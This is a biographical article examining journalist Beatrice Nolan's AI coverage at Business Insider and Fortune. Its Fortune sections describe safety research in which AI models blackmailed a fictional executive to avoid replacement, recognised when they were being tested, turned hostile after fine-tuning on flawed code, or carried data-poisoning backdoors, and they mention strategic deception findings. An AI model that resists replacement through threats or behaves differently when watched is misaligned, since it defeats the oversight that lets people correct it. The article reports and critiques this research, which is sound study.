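# Beatrice Nolan: technology and AI reporter at Business Insider and Fortune

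## Business Insider, 2022 to January 2025

Beatrice Nolan is a journalist in London who covers artificial intelligence for the American business magazine Fortune. Before that she spent three years at Business Insider, a financial and business news website. Her reporting now focuses on frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models.

Those companies also do much of the work on AI safety, which is research and policy aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions. Because the companies also sell the products and choose what to disclose, outsiders depend heavily on what they publish about themselves. A reporter who covers them regularly can sometimes reveal what they had not planned to announce, as Nolan did in March 2026 when she reported the existence of an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos.

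Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which started the commercial race in which these companies compete. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grew out of DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later broke with it, launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

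Little biographical information about Nolan is public. Her Fortune staff page, *Beatrice Nolan*, has a short profile and a dated archive of the stories that carry her name. By early December 2026 the archive ran to 26 pages, with fifteen headlines on the first, which suggests a little under 400 stories in less than two years. For the period before Fortune, the main source is a trade notice by Roush (2025), *Fortune hires Nolan to cover tech in London*, on Talking Biz News, a site that tracks business journalists' job changes. The remaining evidence is Nolan's own journalism. Several of her Business Insider stories remain online in copies on the outlet's Indian site, which left out bylines, and the omission matters in one case below.

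Nolan has a bachelor's degree in English from the University of York. In January 2022 she joined Insider, as Business Insider called itself between February 2021 and November 2023, as a fellow on the careers desk. She later became a tech reporter in the UK, covering technology and the future of work with a focus on AI. Roush gives no date for the change of job. Nolan came to AI through covering the workplace, which helps explain why her first experiments with ChatGPT tested it on the sort of task a careers desk writes about.

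### The cover-letter test

In late December 2022, about a month after ChatGPT's public release, Nolan used it to apply for jobs, an exercise she described in Business Insider's *I asked ChatGPT to write my cover letters* (2022). She gave the chatbot real job descriptions and a few brief sentences about invented work experience. It produced two letters, one for a job as a social-media assistant and one for a job as a purchase ledger clerk, a bookkeeper who mainly records and pays suppliers' invoices. Nolan then sent the letters to two people who assess job applicants for a living: Chris Willsher, a recruitment expert at the British recruiting company Reed, and Stephanie Petry, director of talent attraction at the software company Jobber.

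Both thought the letters could pass for the work of real candidates. Willsher said he would probably follow up with a screening call. He liked the structure but found no detail about the company, and he wanted anecdotes that backed up the applicant's skills and showed some passion for the role. Petry would likely have put the ledger clerk through to the next round, partly to get a better feel for the person. She liked the social-media letter less, finding its tone "too formal and dry" for a job in which she expected creativity, and she thought it read like a junior candidate's writing. Willsher advised job-seekers to let AI draft a template, then check it and build on it.

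Petry's split verdict is the most informative result. The same program wrote both letters from similar instructions, and both were stiff, but the stiffness counted against the applicant much more in one occupation than in the other. This is a modest observation about fit that would have been easy to overlook in a story about whether the chatbot "worked".

The headline was less precise than the article. According to the headline, "multiple hiring managers" said they would have given Nolan an interview, but there were only two. Willsher had spoken of a screening call, which is usually a short conversation before any full interview, and Petry had been willing to advance only one of the two applications. Nolan reported all of this accurately in the text.

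The test is very weak evidence about hiring, and not only because the numbers were small. Nolan included no letters by human applicants, so nobody can tell whether the recruiters would have rated those any higher. Neither recruiter was choosing among competing applications. Nolan also did not report whether they read the letters blind, and Willsher's remark that "we would likely think" a genuine candidate had written the letter sounds like the comment of someone who already knew otherwise. The recruiters complained of missing anecdotes and research, but the chatbot had only a job description and a few sentences of invented experience to work from. An applicant who typed in a real history might have got a better letter from it. To learn whether AI-written letters changed anyone's chances, a researcher would have to send many applications to real vacancies, some with AI-written letters and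 some without, and count the replies.

Nolan said she wanted to try out the chatbot's usefulness on a tedious task, and she did not present the exercise as a study of that kind. As an informal trial, the story has some value as a record of ChatGPT in December 2022 only. Within weeks of the chatbot's release, two professionals found its business letters passable and a bit lifeless.

Other writers also reported on the test, including Landymore in *In a Fresh Horror, ChatGPT Can Apply to Jobs Now*, for the technology site Futurism. Landymore credited Insider but did not name Nolan, and reproduced most of what the two recruiters had said. Landymore also pointed out that Insider had not printed the letters, which meant readers had to trust the recruiters' descriptions.

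Futurism therefore ran its own trial. Landymore's team gave ChatGPT the job description for a social-media assistant at the San Francisco Giants, the baseball team, and asked for a cover letter. The letter was orderly and full of phrases an employer would look for, but Landymore, like the recruiters, thought it badly lacked personality. It also introduced the applicant as "a lifelong Giants fan", which nobody had told the chatbot. Landymore treated this as a joke, but for readers concerned with whether AI systems can be trusted, it is the most revealing detail in either article, because ChatGPT put an invented claim about a person into a document meant for that person's prospective employer. In Nolan's test, Nolan deliberately supplied the false experience. The letters from that test are unpublished, so readers can't check whether ChatGPT added any false claims of its own.

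When Roush announced Nolan's move to Fortune two years later, the notice described some of her stories and "early experiments with ChatGPT" as "widely cited" but listed no citations. Landymore's article is one example, though it credits the test to Business Insider without naming Nolan.

### Jobs, extinction and xAI

During 2023 Insider's coverage of AI widened from what a chatbot could do for one applicant to how the technology might affect whole occupations. In March, Business Insider's *AI systems like ChatGPT could impact 300 million full-time jobs worldwide* (2023) reported an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The subject fell within Nolan's post at the time, but the copy on the Indian site carries no byline. Her authorship is therefore unconfirmed, and the story is better read as an example of the outlet's coverage than as part of her record.

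The Goldman researchers, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, extrapolated from data on job tasks in the United States and Europe. They estimated that generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, could expose 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation if it lived up to its promised capabilities. They found that about two-thirds of current jobs were exposed to some degree, and that AI might substitute for up to a quarter of current work. A job counts as exposed if AI could take over some part of it, whether or not the employer then cuts the job. The bank also expected new kinds of job to appear, and thought that yearly world output could eventually be 7% higher.

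In addition to using the bank's document, Insider's reporter spoke to Manav Raj of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. Raj had co-written an earlier study that ranked legal services as the industry most likely to be affected by technology like ChatGPT. He said this was because legal services contain relatively few occupations, and those were already highly exposed.

Nolan's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (30 May 2023) covered a one-sentence public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, then the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,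 two of the scientists whose research underlies modern AI.

The signatories had only compared priorities. They gave no probability of extinction and did not explain how it might happen, so the sentence does not commit them to the view that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. But the stronger reading in Insider's headline had a source in the heading of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

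Nolan's story mostly added checking and context to the release. The release was newsworthy because of the signatories, and the center told Insider that it had verified them and taken extra measures with the prominent names. DeepMind sent a statement about recognising the "opportunities, risks and downsides" of AI and about its commitment to responsible development. The part Insider quoted did not use the word "extinction". Representatives of Altman and Amodei had not yet answered a request sent outside working hours. Nolan also cited a Reuters poll of more than 4,000 US adults, 61% of whom believed that AI could threaten civilization, and attributed part of the alarm to an "arms race" among the large technology companies. She noted that European lawmakers were working on an AI Act that would ban uses they considered an unacceptable risk.

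The story includes no researcher who doubted the extinction risk and no one who explained it, a gap that matters more in hindsight than it would have on a busy news day. A reader would have learned that the heads of three competing companies had signed a grave warning about their own product, but not the argument behind it.

In a shorter Business Insider piece from 3 November 2023, *Elon Musk says xAI is ready to release its first AI model*, Nolan covered a routine product announcement. Musk had written on X, formerly Twitter, that xAI would release its first model to a "select group" the next day. He claimed that it was the best in existence in some important respects. Nolan attributed the claim to Musk and noted that it was unclear who belonged to the group. Musk's representatives did not immediately reply to her, and the piece includes no test results to support the claim.

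The rest was background on xAI, which Musk had launched in July with the mission of understanding the "true nature of the universe". He later spoke of building a "good AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that would be "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking". He had complained that ChatGPT's underlying model was biased and too "woke". Nolan described the new model as a competitor to OpenAI's GPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama. She also cited Insider's earlier reporting that Musk had been recruiting for such a project. Two of the recruits, Manuel Kroiss and Igor Babuschkin, had worked at DeepMind.

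### The move to Fortune

On 14 January 2025 Roush reported that Fortune had hired Nolan as a technology reporter in London. By then she had discussed AI trends on panels and on radio, including NPR. Roush described the post as a general technology job and did not mention Anthropic, Google DeepMind or AI safety.

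## First year at Fortune, 2025

### From Musk to AI

Nolan's earliest story in Fortune's archive is dated 14 January 2025, the same day as the hiring notice. *Elon Musk buying TikTok is 'pure fiction', says video-sharing platform* (2025) followed up reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal that Chinese officials had discussed letting Musk take over TikTok's American business. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had until 19 January to sell that business or close it. The new material was a sentence TikTok sent to Fortune: "We can't be expected to comment on pure fiction." The story was general business news that any business outlet might have run, and it was not about AI.

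Over the next two months, much of Nolan's work covered American politics. Fortune's archive has a run of fifteen Nolan headlines dated 4 to 20 March. Eight concern Musk's companies, the foreign-aid agency USAID, or DOGE, the federal cost-cutting team associated with Musk. Seven mention AI, including one of the DOGE stories, about a chatbot for government work.

By early summer, Nolan's coverage had shifted toward AI. Fortune filed fourteen of the fifteen stories from 10 June to 4 July under "AI", and twelve of the fifteen from mid-September to mid-October. These labels exaggerate the shift a little, because in March Fortune filed a story about OpenAI's safety policy under "Tech", while in June its "AI" stories included one about whether Musk uses a computer. Counting by subject gives a similar result, though, with thirteen of the fifteen June and July headlines about AI or the companies that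 make it. Musk's departure from the government at the end of May probably explains part of the shift.

### Flawed code

Nolan's *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code* (2025), another story from 4 March, falls just outside that run of fifteen. It covered an experiment in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The researchers, including Jan Betley and Owain Evans, used 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary programming request, such as writing a function that copies a file, with an answer containing a security flaw. Quanta Magazine (2025) later explained that the researchers never labelled the code as insecure in the data.

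The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming. They praised Hitler as a "misunderstood genius", suggested sleeping pills as a cure for boredom and proposed that AI should enslave humans. Evans said that the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning ones at odds with human values and intentions, 20% of the time, while the original version never did.

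The headline said the models "began supporting the Nazis", which implies more consistent behaviour than one bad answer in five. Nolan gave the 20% figure further down but did not explain which questions it referred to, so a reader could not tell how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. The article was more careful about the science. Nolan told readers that the results came from a research setting, not from everyday use of AI apps. She also distinguished these models from "jailbroken" ones, which a user has pushed into producing harmful content. The experiment mattered because nobody had asked for the hostility, either in training or in the questions.

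Nolan took her quotations from the paper's abstract and from Evans's posts on X, where he admitted that the team could not fully explain the effect. The study later appeared in the journal Nature, and Nature Asia reported that researchers still needed to find out why the effect occurs and how to prevent it.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails revealing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

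The next day Fortune published Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down* (2025). The headline did not mention that this happened in a test, so anyone who saw only the headline would have thought the engineer was real. The first sentence, which described a model that "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", did not correct that impression. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also left the test out of its headline, although "shows ability" is weaker than "threatened". Editors often write headlines, so Nolan may not have written Fortune's.

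Readers who went past the headline would soon have learned that the scenario was fictional. A short summary under the headline mentioned a "fictional test", and Nolan described the pretend company and the prompt about long-term consequences in the second paragraph. She explained that the scenario left the model "only two real options", to accept replacement or attempt blackmail, and called the test "fictional and highly contrived". She also quoted Anthropic's statement that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself.

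She wrote "most" without giving a percentage, though the system card included one. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic reported blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied different values.

The affair also drew attention away from other findings in the same article. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Opus 4, which it found more strategically deceptive than any frontier model it had previously studied. Early versions would also help plan terrorist attacks if prompted. Anthropic said it had largely fixed this by restoring a dataset accidentally omitted from training. That is arguably the more worrying disclosure of the two, because the model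 lost much of its resistance to dangerous requests through a simple mistake, without any elaborate plot.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections against theft and misuse than it had used before, the third level on its own scale. It confirmed to Fortune that the model did not need the fourth level.

A month later Anthropic published a wider study, *Agentic misalignment*, which tested sixteen models from several companies in similar scenarios. Fortune ran Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025) on 23 June. How the researchers obtained the 96% matters for judging that headline.

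Each model played "Alex", an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction). Alex read a company's email and could send messages without human approval. Anthropic told it that its primary goal was to serve American interests. The emails then showed that the company was adopting a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that day with a system that had the opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

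Anthropic then ruled out the honest alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers did this so that any model that misbehaved would do so in the same way, which made it easy to count the cases and compare models. They ran the scenario 100 times for each model and classified the results with another Claude model and simple text matching.

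Nolan reported five of the blackmail rates correctly: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. But she called DeepSeek's rate "the lowest", which was true only of those five. Seven of the sixteen models scored lower. GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, resorted to blackmail in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B in 9%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, after which its rate was 12%. She was therefore also wrong to report that all the leading models "behaved similarly".

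The mistake probably began with Anthropic's presentation. The first chart in its account shows only five models, all at 79% or above, and the passage that gives Nolan's figures also lists mostly high-scoring models. The chart with all sixteen comes much later. Anthropic showed, as it intended, that the problem extended beyond Claude, but a reporter who stopped at the first chart would have thought the results were more uniform than they were.

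The headline also makes a smaller error. It gave 96% as the rate when models' "goals or existence is threatened", but the figure comes from runs that combined a conflict over goals with a threat of replacement. Anthropic did find that either could be enough to set off harmful behaviour, and that no model misbehaved when neither was present.

Readers could learn in general terms how artificial the tests were from Nolan's article, but not from its headline. She called the original Opus test "highly engineered" and quoted the researchers' admission that they had forced "binary choices between failure and harm". For an even more extreme scenario, in which a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, she included Anthropic's own description, "extremely contrived". She did not describe the goal that Anthropic had assigned or how it had blocked the alternatives. With those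 details, readers could have judged the artificiality for themselves.

She also left out Anthropic's statement that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. This was probably the most useful sentence in the study for Fortune's readers, many of whom must decide whether to use AI agents at their companies. Nolan came close to it when she wrote that current models were not in a position to engage in these scenarios, but that concerns their opportunity to act this way rather than evidence of whether they had. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment, which Nolan had sent outside working hours.

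Some of the missing details would have made the results look worse. Anthropic never told a model to blackmail anyone, and models often disobeyed direct commands not to. In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. This is some evidence against the most common objection to the study, that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, since one would then expect more blackmail when Claude took the scenario for a test. However, the result depends on what Claude wrote about its situation, which may not reliably reflect how it reached its decision.

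Other outlets covered the study similarly. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* appeared the day the study was released. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, defended such tests against the complaint that they are unrealistic. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark that Willison (2026) reproduced, that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The headlines were as vivid as the researchers had hoped, and the artificial set-up was mostly explained in the articles underneath.

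Anthropic has since reduced the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training them directly on cases resembling the test also improved their scores, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. According to a summary on the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on the blackmail test, compared with 96% for Opus 4.

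*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Later that year, Nolan wrote another story about why agents misbehave.

### Noticing tests, and poisoned data

A score of zero is also harder to interpret if the model recognises the test. Nolan had covered this problem in *'I think you're testing me'* (2025), published on 6 October, a week after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a check for political sycophancy, or flattering agreement with a user's politics, the model wrote that it thought it was being tested and would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". The evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy". Similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario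 was strange.

The headline's claim that the model knows "when it's being evaluated" was a strong one to base on about 13% of transcripts. That figure may also underestimate awareness, because it counts only transcripts in which the model openly showed suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the earlier report that Nolan credited, compared relying on such admissions to expecting an exam cheat to inform the supervisor. It also described how Anthropic had tried to use interpretability techniques to look for awareness inside the model. Nolan left out that part, which addressed the weakness in the 13% figure.

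She did include the most important caveat, which was that Anthropic still considered the model safe and called it its "most aligned" yet. The company also treated the result as an urgent sign that it needed more realistic tests. Apollo Research, which had also tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", meaning that some of the good behaviour might have depended on the model recognising the test.

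The second half of Nolan's article reported that Sonnet 4.5 was also aware of how much text it could still process in one session. Cognition, a company that builds AI coding tools, had found that the model consistently underestimated the remaining space and sometimes cut corners or left work unfinished as a result. Cognition fixed this by turning on a setting that allowed a million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) and capping actual use at 200,000, so the model never came near the limit it was tracking. Nolan explained what the fault could mean for legal review or financial modelling, work that many of Fortune's readers pay for.

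Eight days later, standing in for a colleague on Fortune's AI newsletter, Nolan wrote *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (2025). It covered a study by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. The study found that 250 documents were enough to create a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. In the experiment, the phrase only made the model produce gibberish. The results suggested that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share, which for a large model would mean millions of documents.

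Nolan overstated one point when she wrote that the attack had affected "the largest models on the market". The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes tests on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Qwen3-235B, one of the models in the blackmail study, has 235 billion. The finding may well hold for models of that size, but the researchers had not tested any. Nolan did report their caution that the gibberish attack was unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models.

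For this story, unlike her other research stories, Nolan interviewed one of the study's authors, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute. He told her he worried about a trigger phrase that would make a model drop its safety training, and about a model that became slightly less helpful to a particular group of people, since a partial failure is harder to detect than an outright refusal. He recommended that developers check the sources of their data as manufacturers check suppliers, and mentioned preliminary evidence that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. Nolan closed with her own argument that the AI industry is preoccupied with scale and that "bigger doesn't always mean safer".

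### OpenAI's critics and the California law

Nolan based most of her research stories on documents that companies or scientists had published. Her stories about OpenAI's conduct relied on former employees and campaigners, and OpenAI did not respond to any of those stories.

Nolan published *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025) on 7 March, in the middle of the DOGE stories. The dispute was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first withheld in 2019, citing the danger of misuse. In a new post on safety, OpenAI presented that caution as excessive and attributed it to an old belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in one sudden leap. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", which meant releasing systems, watching how people used them and adjusting the safeguards.

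Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions. He praised most of the post but rejected its account of GPT-2. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the release was already an example of iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap. He was more concerned that if a company dismisses past caution as a mistake, staff who want to delay a future model may first have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

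Nolan also reported views other than Brundage's. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's future systems. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, said the post felt like "marketing". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Nobody in the article defended the approach. The article's best evidence for OpenAI's side is Nolan's report that many academics in 2019 thought the company's fears were overblown or even a publicity stunt. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment, and Brundage declined to comment further.

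*New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025), published on 20 June, had less new material. It covered complaints about OpenAI's governance and leadership that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, had compiled from lawsuits, press reports, open letters and social media. Nolan noted that much of this was already public. She recalled the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and cited earlier reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that two senior colleagues, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, had expressed doubts about his leadership.

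Some of the other critics had joined or founded a competitor. Dario Amodei now ran Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, had moved there. Nolan stated both connections. Readers need to know about them, particularly when a report gathers many complaints and so makes them look more independent of one another than they are, but the connections don't make the criticism false. OpenAI again did not respond.

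Nolan's *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025), published on 30 September, covered SB 53. The state law requires major AI companies to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns and lets California's attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that fail to comply. The Governor of California (2025) announced that a state department would recommend updates to the law every year.

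The duty to publish was relevant to the companies Nolan regularly covered. In her May article on Opus 4, she had noted that Google and OpenAI drew criticism for late or missing safety reports.

The companies were more forthcoming this time. Anthropic had supported the bill, and its co-founder Jack Clark applauded the governor for signing it. OpenAI, which had not endorsed it, told news outlets it was "pleased" that California had created a path towards harmonising with federal rules. Meta called the law "a positive step". Nolan again quoted Brundage, who thought the law was a step forward but that its penalties were weak. He wanted technically robust evaluations by third parties.

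The sharpest disagreement was over small companies. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups and lead to fifty different sets of state rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune that the concerns about start-ups were "overblown". He said the law applied only to companies that train models with computing power costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and exempted those with less than $500 million in annual revenue from some of its duties. Woodside's reply addresses most of McCune's concern about start-ups, but not his objection to separate rules in every state.

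## The Anthropic leak stories and new roles, January to August 2026

Nolan's research stories in 2025 mostly relied on published documents. On 26 March 2026, Fortune published two of her stories, two minutes apart, about documents that Anthropic had left in the open by mistake. Fortune labelled both "Exclusive". *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) covered the security lapse. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) covered Claude Mythos, the model that the files described.

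### The unsecured files

Anthropic published its blog with an off-the-shelf content management system, which kept images, PDFs and draft pages in one store. Uploaded files were public unless staff changed a setting, and they had not changed it for some files. The drafts did not appear on Anthropic's website, but a person with some technical knowledge could find out what the store contained and open the files directly without logging in.

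Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material. Pauwels found close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Many were discarded banners and logos. A few were more sensitive, including a draft blog post announcing a new model and an image whose title mentioned an employee's "parental leave". One PDF described an invitation-only retreat for the heads of large European companies at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend.

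Nolan's reporting revealed the leak, but it is not clear who found the store. She did not explain in either story how Fortune learned of it, and she did not claim to have found it herself. In the second story, she wrote that Pauwels and Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had "separately located and reviewed" the documents, so one of them may have come across the files before Fortune did. Quartz credited the discovery to Nolan and reported that both researchers assessed the documents at Fortune's request. Nolan described only Pauwels as having been asked by Fortune to assess them.

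Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on the day of publication, and Anthropic closed the store before the stories appeared, so readers could not go looking for the remaining files. Anthropic's reply also gave Nolan her best evidence that the draft was authentic. Until then, the case for its authenticity had depended on where it was stored and on its format, a web page with headings and a publication date.

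Anthropic confirmed it was training and testing a general-purpose model "with meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". It called the model "a step change" and the most capable it had built, and said a small group of customers already had access. It also confirmed the retreat, which it described as one of a series. Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error" in configuring the system and said none of its AI tools were involved. Nolan had reason to ask about the tools because Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own software development.

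An Anthropic spokesperson played down the rest, describing the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication" and saying they did not involve customer data, core infrastructure or security architecture. Nolan had not reported that they did. The retreat document and the image about parental leave, however, do not look like drafts for publication.

Anthropic made much stronger claims in the draft than in its statements to Fortune. In the draft, the company called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It neither repeated nor withdrew that warning in the statements Nolan quoted. She rightly attributed the warning to the document, since the draft was unpublished. The draft was also for a product announcement, so Anthropic had commercial reasons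 to describe the model as powerful, and the story included no outside assessment of the model.

The draft used two names, Mythos and Capybara. Nolan wrote that they appeared to refer to the same model, and evidence soon supported her. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions of the post that had reportedly surfaced online by the next day. They differed only in the name, and in the Capybara version Anthropic had forgotten to change "Claude Mythos" in the subtitle.

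The weakest passage is at the end of the first story, where Nolan argued that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's own, make such exposed files much easier to find. The claim is plausible, but she named no source for it and did not indicate that anyone had used such a tool in this case.

The Decoder and Quartz both credited Fortune with the story. So did a news report on Anthropic's next announcement that ran in Insurance Journal as *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) and, two days later, in Cyprus Mail as *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with big tech partners* (2026). According to that report, Fortune's story had driven down the shares of cybersecurity companies. Nolan later wrote that shares in seven companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had fallen between 5% and 11% because investors feared AI models would reduce demand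 for conventional security products. She noted that the same fear had surfaced a month earlier, when Anthropic launched a security tool. She did not report how the wider market moved, so it is uncertain how much of the fall her story caused.

### From the leak to a public release

Five days after the exclusives, Anthropic made another mistake when it uploaded the full source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool, to a platform where developers share software, instead of only the finished version. Someone else revealed the leak first, in a post on X. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reported that it covered about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files.

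Nolan wrote that the Claude Code leak might harm Anthropic more than the leaked draft had, because competitors could now study and copy the tool's "harness". The harness is the software that gives the model instructions for using other tools and sets limits on its behaviour, and some of Claude Code's abilities come from it. The leak did not include the model's weights, the parameters needed to run Claude itself.

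Anthropic again blamed human error and said it was "not a security breach". Paz, whom Nolan also interviewed for this story, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. He was inferring this from the result, without inside knowledge of the company's procedures. Anthropic, which knew its procedures but had an interest in defending them, told Fortune that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. Nolan printed both accounts without resolving the disagreement. In an editor's note, Fortune said it had updated the article with further comment from Anthropic and one source's clarifications of technical details, but it did not list the changes. Nolan also wrote that Anthropic had exposed an early version of the same tool's code in February 2025.

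Anthropic officially announced Mythos on 7 April. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) described Project Glasswing, under which selected companies could use a preview version to find and repair flaws in their own software. About 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. This was close to the plan in the leaked draft, in which Anthropic proposed giving defenders a head start, so the announcement confirmed Nolan's March reporting on both the model and the plan.

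Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Nolan attributed all these figures to Anthropic and quoted no independent security researcher that day.

Three days later, in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), she quoted several. She asked whether keeping Mythos from the public would achieve much if attackers could do similar things with models they already had. The main evidence that they could came from AISLE, an AI security company, which found that free, openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

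AISLE's test was much easier than the task Mythos had performed, because its researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the models only those pieces. Nolan stated this limitation clearly. She also reported a possible way around it: an attacker could cut a large program into pieces and feed them to a small model one at a time. But most of those pieces would contain no serious flaw, and the article does not report how often the small models raised false alarms. An attacker who had to check thousands of false alarms by hand would have gained little. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Fortune that the hard part was finding a weakness in millions of lines of code and then proving that it worked. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might match Mythos in skilled hands, and that it was "naive" to assume others could not soon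 replicate its results.

On this evidence, restricting Mythos could still delay unskilled attackers but would do less against experts. Under the subheading "What enterprises should do," Nolan included advice that companies not yet using AI to secure their systems might already be falling behind. Several of the people she quoted worked for security companies. She identified their employers but did not point out that such companies benefit when customers are worried.

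On 23 April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors. The Fortune story is not in Nolan's archive.

The 10 April article had raised a second objection, that a private company was deciding who could defend themselves. Nolan developed it in an interview with Yoshua Bengio, published on 17 April as *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (2026). Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, told her it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He wanted a regulator for advanced AI modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and an agreement that included China, whose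 best models he thought were about six months behind America's.

Bengio objected to Anthropic deciding who could use Mythos, but he was not asking for a general release. He warned that open models, which anyone can download and modify, could be even more dangerous because users can strip out the safeguards. Some of the open-source developers in Nolan's earlier article did want a general release, so that every defender could use the model. They shared Bengio's dislike of Anthropic's control over access, but a regulator of the kind he wanted might well have kept the model restricted.

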